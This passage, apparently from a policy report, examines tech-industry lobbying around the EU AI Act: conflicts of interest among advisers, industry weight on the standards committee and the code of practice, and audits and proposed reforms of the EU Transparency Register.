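Andrea Renda of CEPS also sat on the Commission's high-level expert group on AI, whose seven requirements for trustworthy AI shaped the first draft of the act. He held the Google Chair of Digital Innovation at the College of Europe throughout that time. Nearly half of the group's 52 members represented businesses, including Google and IBM. Schyns found that nine of the academics and civil society members had funding ties to big tech companies. One was the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, who joined a short-lived Google advisory council while he was in the group.

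Renda and Floridi have both said they saw no conflict between the funding and their role as experts, and the Commission did not consider the nine members' ties serious enough to exclude them. Renda's link was public, since his title included the sponsor's name. Another member, the ethicist Thomas Metzinger, said the group had deleted "red lines", uses of AI that it would have declared non-negotiable, and called the outcome "ethics-washing". His account is evidence of a dispute inside the group, but it doesn't establish that the members with Google funding caused the deletion, since companies held nearly half the seats in their own name.

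### The standards committee

Lobbying on the AI Act continued after its adoption, in venues that the register and the meeting records don't cover. The act states its requirements for high-risk systems, such as "risk management", in general terms and leaves the detail to technical standards. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the act. In May 2023 the Commission asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards, and they gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21.

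CEN and CENELEC publish no list of the committee's members, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else attended or whom they work for. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people who said online, mainly on LinkedIn, that they took part. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society. These shares are rough because people who publicize their committee work online are not a random sample of participants.

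In January 2025 the European Commission told CEO that industry "still represents the majority of participants", though civil society was better represented than in other work on safety standards. But in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, it cited a committee survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. Both statements could be true if the independents include consultants, whom CEO grouped with companies, or if industry members were less likely to fill in the survey. Outsiders can't check because the results are behind a login.

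Some of the sponsors are undisclosed because consultants on the committee don't have to say publicly who their clients are. A company with offices in several countries can also join several national delegations. One expert, who asked for anonymity, described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to "all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the consumer organisation BEUC, said she had seen an expert defend a comment from another country's expert who worked for the same company.

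CEO asked the Commission to apply the transparency rules for its own expert groups, and complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. The Commission answered that those rules would require experts to declare that they have no conflicts of interest, which would exclude AI companies and the expertise the committee needs. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but publishing a list of members and their employers would exclude nobody. The Commission said that it had no record of the experts' employers, and that it would have to assess how disclosure would affect the two bodies' business model.

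The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the public must have access to finished standards. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the court had not decided whether this extends to minutes and lists of participants. She closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration, according to the case record published with the reply of the European Commission (2026). Two days later, she announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that she had nevertheless asked for more openness.

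### The code of practice

The act relies on a voluntary code of practice to set out what providers of general-purpose models should do. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission began drafting it in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment, as Euronews reported. In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the model developers.

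Google was right about the headcount, but CEO and LobbyControl found that the developers had better access. Their investigation drew on interviews and leaked or released lobby papers. Model developers attended separate workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups. Fifteen of the invited companies, nearly half, were American. Some 350 other organisations could not attend, and sources said they never received the minutes. In the larger meetings, these organisations had to submit questions beforehand and vote for the ones they wanted answered, and they could not unmute themselves. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society.

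Tech companies again lobbied national governments. Google and Microsoft each sent member states a paper asking, in identical wording, to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the risks that providers must assess to an optional list. CEO and LobbyControl took the shared wording as proof that the two companies had coordinated, though both could have copied from a trade association. The third draft included the change. This sequence is stronger evidence of influence than a count of meetings, but the drafters may have had other reasons for the change.

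In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was again giving a few leading US companies privileged access as drafting of the code neared its end.

CEPS was also one of three contractors that the Commission hired to support the process. The others were Wavestone, which won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and Intellera, which belongs to Accenture, a consultancy that partners with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Insiders said that the contractors collected questions for meetings and reviewed or summarised the written comments that went to the drafters. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, and the other two did not respond. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told CEO and LobbyControl that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest, but that it would be important to know whether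 the contractors had declared them and whether the Commission had checked. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two groups took the matter to the Ombudsman in June 2025.

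## Audits of the register and proposals for reform

Organisations write their own entries in the register, including companies' lobbying budgets and think tanks' funders. The European Court of Auditors tested those entries in its 2024 report, which covers 2019 to 2022, a period that includes the first 20 months of the AI Act negotiations.

### What the auditors tested

The auditors extracted all 12,653 entries in the register on 5 October 2022 and compared them with payments in the Commission's accounting system. This comparison can reveal misstated EU grants, but not whether Google or Microsoft declared their lobbying costs accurately, because the Commission doesn't pay those costs. The auditors also tested the entries for completeness and accuracy, and found duplicate registrations, inconsistent or incomplete financial data and blank mandatory fields.

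The auditors then examined 100 registrants more closely, along with the register secretariat's checks on them. They chose these registrants for their risk of error, for example because a mandatory field was blank or the declared costs did not fit the number of lobbyists. The sample therefore cannot be used to estimate the error rate for the whole register. The auditors also found that the secretariat had documented its checks poorly.

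In its formal reply to the audit, *EU Transparency Register*, the European Commission blamed most of the data problems on the move to the 2021 agreement. More than 11,000 registrants had to fill in a new form by 30 April 2022, and the secretariat could not start systematic checks until that deadline had passed. The auditors took their data only five months later. The transition is a reasonable explanation for blank fields, but it doesn't explain why the secretariat made so little use of its own IT system, which flags inconsistent entries automatically.

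The auditors found that 1,207 of the 3,529 registrants calling themselves NGOs, platforms or networks (about a third) said they represented their own interests or those of their members, and so did not have to name their funders. Some may have chosen correctly, since a federation of associations does represent its members, and the auditors described the practice as a risk, not as proven evasion. But registrants can pick any category regardless of their legal form, and the auditors found no evidence that the secretariat had systematically checked the choices of NGOs registered before the 2021 agreement.

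Companies can use the same freedom to hide their spending. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech now edges out Big Energy in EU lobbying* (2022), at least 380 companies, trade associations, consultancies and law firms had declared themselves "non-commercial" and so disclosed no lobbying budget.

### Where the 76% figure comes from

BEUC's blog post *The Transparency Register* says that two civil society organisations found in 2022 that 76% of the top lobbyists' entries in the register were inaccurate. The figure appears to be six years older. Banks (2016), in *EU transparency register inaccurate, say campaigners*, reported that LobbyFacts had examined the 51 organisations with the highest declared spending and thought only 12 were likely to be among the biggest lobbyists. The other 39 make up 76% of the 51.

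Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO) and LobbyControl, which run LobbyFacts, did a similar exercise in 2022. CEO's *LobbyFacts, relaunched EU data website, reveals major companies have increased lobby spending* (2022) reports that 36 of the 51 entries declaring €4.5 million or more (71%) looked far too high. None of the 27 entries declaring at least €10 million seemed plausible.

In both years LobbyFacts compared declared spending with other signs of lobbying, which in 2016 were meetings with senior Commission officials and passes to Parliament's buildings. An organisation that declares €10 million in spending but has no such meetings or passes has probably made a mistake. The method could wrongly flag a group that spends its money on advertising or research, but dozens of unknown organisations are unlikely to do this on such a scale.

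Neither percentage applies to the rest of the register, because mistakes that inflate spending are concentrated at the top of the spending table. An organisation moves to the top if it types an extra zero or enters its whole turnover as its lobbying costs.

The secretariat's response in 2022 is better evidence than either percentage, because the secretariat followed up each case with the registrant. CEO and LobbyControl had sent it about 430 suspect entries, including those of the supposedly non-commercial companies. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Complaint to EU lobby transparency register* (2022) includes the result from January 2023, which was that only 3% of the entries had been correct from the start. Registrants corrected 59%, and the secretariat removed the other 38%. The complainants had clearly picked bad entries, but those 430 were only about 3% of the register.

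### What errors do to spending totals

*The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League*, published in June 2026 by the campaign groups LobbyControl and CEO, adds up the annual lobbying spending that the biggest corporate lobbyists, 173 companies and trade associations, had declared by 11 May. The total was almost €382 million. Tech accounted for €73 million, more than any other sector.

The two groups began with 189 entries of €1 million or more and dropped 16 that they considered implausibly high. None of those 16 registrants had a Brussels office or a Parliament pass. The groups left out consultancies and law firms to avoid counting the same money twice. For everyone else they used the lower end of the declared cost bracket, so Meta, which is in the open-ended top bracket, counts as €10 million.

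LobbyControl thinks the true figure is higher because companies under-report. Its examples include the food company Danone, which cut its declared costs in February 2026 from at least €400,000 to between €50,000 and €99,999, while still listing a Brussels office and 2.5 full-time lobbyists. Danone's entry could have an innocent explanation. The European Biogas Association, however, declared total costs in the same bracket but also said it had paid €156,000 to outside lobbyists, so at least one of its figures must be wrong.

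The corrections that followed a complaint in 2025, by contrast, mostly lowered declared spending. Registrants added €2.45 million and subtracted €23.1 million, and entries worth another €22.2 million disappeared from the register. About 95% of the €47.7 million in corrections was therefore over-reported spending. Adding up the raw register data is likely to give a total that is too high.

Large companies may still under-report often. An unknown firm stands out when it appears next to Meta in the spending table, but a well-known company that declares half of its real costs looks normal, and outsiders would need its accounts to prove the error. After the 16 implausible entries are removed, the remaining mistakes probably make the €382 million figure too low, as LobbyControl argues, but nobody knows by how much.

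Amazon is the clearest example of under-declared lobbying spending from the AI Act period. *Amazon's EU lobbying spend hits €5M* (Kroet, 2024) reports that, after NGOs complained, the company raised its declared spending for 2023, the year of the trilogues, from €2.75 million to €5 million.

Corrections like this also complicate comparisons over time. The 173 organisations declared 49% more in 2026 than in 2020, and Amazon's figure rose from €1.75 million to €9 million. If Amazon's 2020 entry was as incomplete as its first entry for 2023, part of that rise reflects better reporting. The upward trend is still fairly clear, since Apple, Meta and Qualcomm each declared increases of more than €3 million.

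### Checks and penalties

In 2022 the secretariat had the equivalent of ten full-time staff, spread across the three institutions. The three heads of unit in charge had to take every decision jointly, and they met about once a month. From 2019 to 2022 the secretariat checked an average of 34% of registrants a year, but it had no rota to ensure it eventually checked them all.

The secretariat removed an average of 990 registrants a year, either after these checks or because they had missed their annual update. Complaints and investigations led to only six removals over the four years. The secretariat can ban an organisation from registering again for between 20 working days and two years, and it did this once.

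The number is low partly because the secretariat usually lets registrants correct their entries. After the 2025 complaint, nine corporate lobbies did so, including Nestlé, which had under-reported by €850,000, and the software company Oracle. In The Brussels Times' *Major companies found to be misreporting EU lobbying spending*, Vicky Cann of CEO called it "pretty shocking" that such companies "do not incur any penalty". Allowing corrections is probably the quickest way to get better data, but it also means that a company that under-reports can expect, at worst, to have to correct its entry if someone notices.

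The secretariat has also accepted weak explanations. In July 2022 BEUC complained about the No-Nutriscore Alliance, a group that opposed a colour-coded nutrition label, and Must & Partners, a Brussels consultancy. The same person had founded and managed both, but their entries did not properly show this connection. The alliance claimed to have no members or affiliates, yet said other entities gave it occasional "assistance". The secretariat asked a few questions, accepted small changes and closed the case.

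In February 2024 the Ombudsman found that this was maladministration. According to BEUC, she said that the secretariat should have asked for more information and, where necessary, checked the answers against independent sources. By then, the alliance had left the register. The secretariat later said, in a reply on the Ombudsman's website, that it would clarify what counts as an "affiliation" in its guidance and registration form. Anyone trying to find out who is behind a start-up network or a small-business forum faces the same problem, although this case did not concern AI.

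The secretariat has since done more checks. Navarro and colleagues reported that in 2024 it examined 3,536 new applications and 4,441 existing entries. Those existing entries made up about a third of the register, so at that rate it would take three years to check them all. In 2025, up to 19 November, the secretariat carried out over 6,000 checks on applications but only about 1,800 on existing entries.

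The total was roughly the same in both years. The registration requirement for management staff brought in thousands of new applicants in 2025, and the secretariat seems to have handled them by checking fewer old entries. At the 2025 pace, the secretariat would need more than eight years to check the roughly 17,000 entries in the register as of April 2026. Many of those are recent and passed an initial check, but that check focuses on the applicant's eligibility and comes too early to catch mistakes in later updates.

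### The auditors' recommendations

The auditors addressed their recommendations to all three institutions or to the joint secretariat. The Commission gave these replies:

| Recommendation | European Commission's reply |
|---|---|
| Agree on a common definition of "meeting" that covers all scheduled exchanges | Accepted, without promising that Parliament and the Council would agree |
| Let directors and more senior managers meet only registered lobbyists | Rejected |
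| Publish unscheduled meetings where lobbying took place | Rejected |
| Check every registrant at least once in three years, and always follow up automated warnings | Accepted |
| Compare declared EU grants with the Commission's accounts | Accepted; the Commission would "explore the possibility" |
| Check whether registrants have chosen the right category of interests | Accepted |
| Document every check | Accepted |

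The Commission rejected the rule for directors because it considered its existing rules "proportionate and efficient". Later the same year it adopted a stricter version that extends to heads of unit, and Parliament followed in 2025. The Council's secretariat had not done so by November 2025, although it told staff below the top level to consult their managers and consider carefully whether to meet unregistered lobbyists.

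The Commission objected that nobody could monitor or enforce a duty to publish unscheduled meetings. Nobody can check whether an official reported a chat at a reception, but the same is largely true of scheduled meetings, which the Commission does require officials to publish, so this is a weak reason to have no rule. A better argument is that officials would struggle to decide when small talk had turned into lobbying.

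The auditors also asked the secretariat to improve the register's website with charts comparing lobbyists, links to MEPs' meetings, and the full history of organisations that had left. One lobbyist in their sample had missed its annual update and registered again a month later under a new number, so its earlier record disappeared from the public site. By November 2025 the secretariat had linked register entries to the meetings that MEPs declare.

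The auditors had criticised the secretariat for having no rules of procedure. It now has such rules, according to the EU Transparency Register's *Structure*. The register's *Documents* dates their publication to 25 August 2026, the same day as the annual report for 2025.

### Reforms that campaigners want

CEO and LobbyControl's main demand is a register based on law, with fines for false entries. LobbyFacts was already asking for this in 2016, when its spokesperson Erik Wesselius said the Commission had tried "the carrot approach" since 2008 and "now it is time for the stick". The auditors agreed that fines are legally impossible under the current agreement, but did not examine whether the EU should replace it with a law.

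The Commission replied that national registers based on penalties are not clearly better at making lobbyists comply. It gave no data, and the auditors listed the maximum fines in several countries but did not measure whether those fines made entries more accurate. The strongest evidence for fines is indirect. Large companies corrected their figures only after campaigners complained, which suggests they had little reason to get them right earlier. Fines would change that only if the secretariat had enough staff to find the errors, and LobbyControl says it does not.

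Fines for false entries would also not address contacts that fall outside the rules. Daniel Freund's proposal to extend the rules to everyone involved in political matters would close much of the gap for junior Commission staff, and the Commission could adopt it by changing its own decision.

Lobbying of national diplomats is harder to regulate. In 2016, as Banks reported, the Dutch ambassador to the EU, Pieter de Gooijer, said that some countries still opposed lobbying rules for their permanent representations. The 2021 agreement addresses the sovereignty objection by letting each government adopt its own rules for its representation and have them published in the register. By September 2023, governments had notified only their joint declaration about presidencies.

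CEO and LobbyControl want every registrant to provide the same financial information, so that spending and funding are easier to compare. If all registrants had to name their large contributors, as non-commercial bodies already do, readers could see which tech companies pay most of a trade association's budget. The auditors' proposal to check registrants' categories is more modest, since it would only expose NGOs and companies that had registered in the wrong category.

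In October 2026, TI EU called for mandatory registration for targeted consultations, in which the Commission asks selected organisations for their views. The Commission held five such events, called "reality check" workshops, before it proposed the digital omnibus, which would amend the AI Act. LobbyControl counted 114 companies and nine civil society organisations among the 138 participants. Registration would reveal more about whom those participants represent, but it would not make the invitations more balanced.

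LobbyControl also wants an independent body to oversee lobbying rules, since the institutions supervise themselves. In May 2024, eight EU institutions and advisory bodies agreed to create an ethics body, but its task is to develop common standards for politicians' conduct, and the agreement gives it no power to investigate individual cases or check register entries.

Some proposals go beyond transparency. CEO and LobbyControl want "firewalls" that would limit the tech industry's access to officials who make digital policy, modelled on existing restrictions on tobacco companies. The comparison is open to dispute, because officials who regulate AI models need technical information that often only the developers have.

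### The 2025 review

The 2021 agreement required the three institutions to review it by 2 July 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory called the review a crucial opportunity to introduce legally binding rules, and the auditors had timed their work to inform it.

The register's own secretariat prepared the main document for the review, an overview of how the agreement was working. On 21 May 2025 the management board, made up of the three institutions' secretaries-general, endorsed the overview and noted that the register worked well and remained fit for purpose. The board left each institution free to make its own assessment.

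National delegations in the Council agreed with the board on 20 June. In a note to the member states' ambassadors, *Interinstitutional Agreement on a mandatory Transparency Register* (2025), the Council of the European Union recorded the delegations' conclusion that "there is no need to revise" the agreement and asked the ambassadors to confirm this conclusion. The note does not mention the audit.

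Parliament and the Commission took part in the board's decision through their secretaries-general, and the 2021 agreement was still the register's legal basis in 2026. The Council presidency said that the institutions could make further improvements within the existing framework. The framework allows better checks, and the Council's secretariat could extend the registration requirement to more of its staff, as the Commission and Parliament have done, but fines would still require a law.
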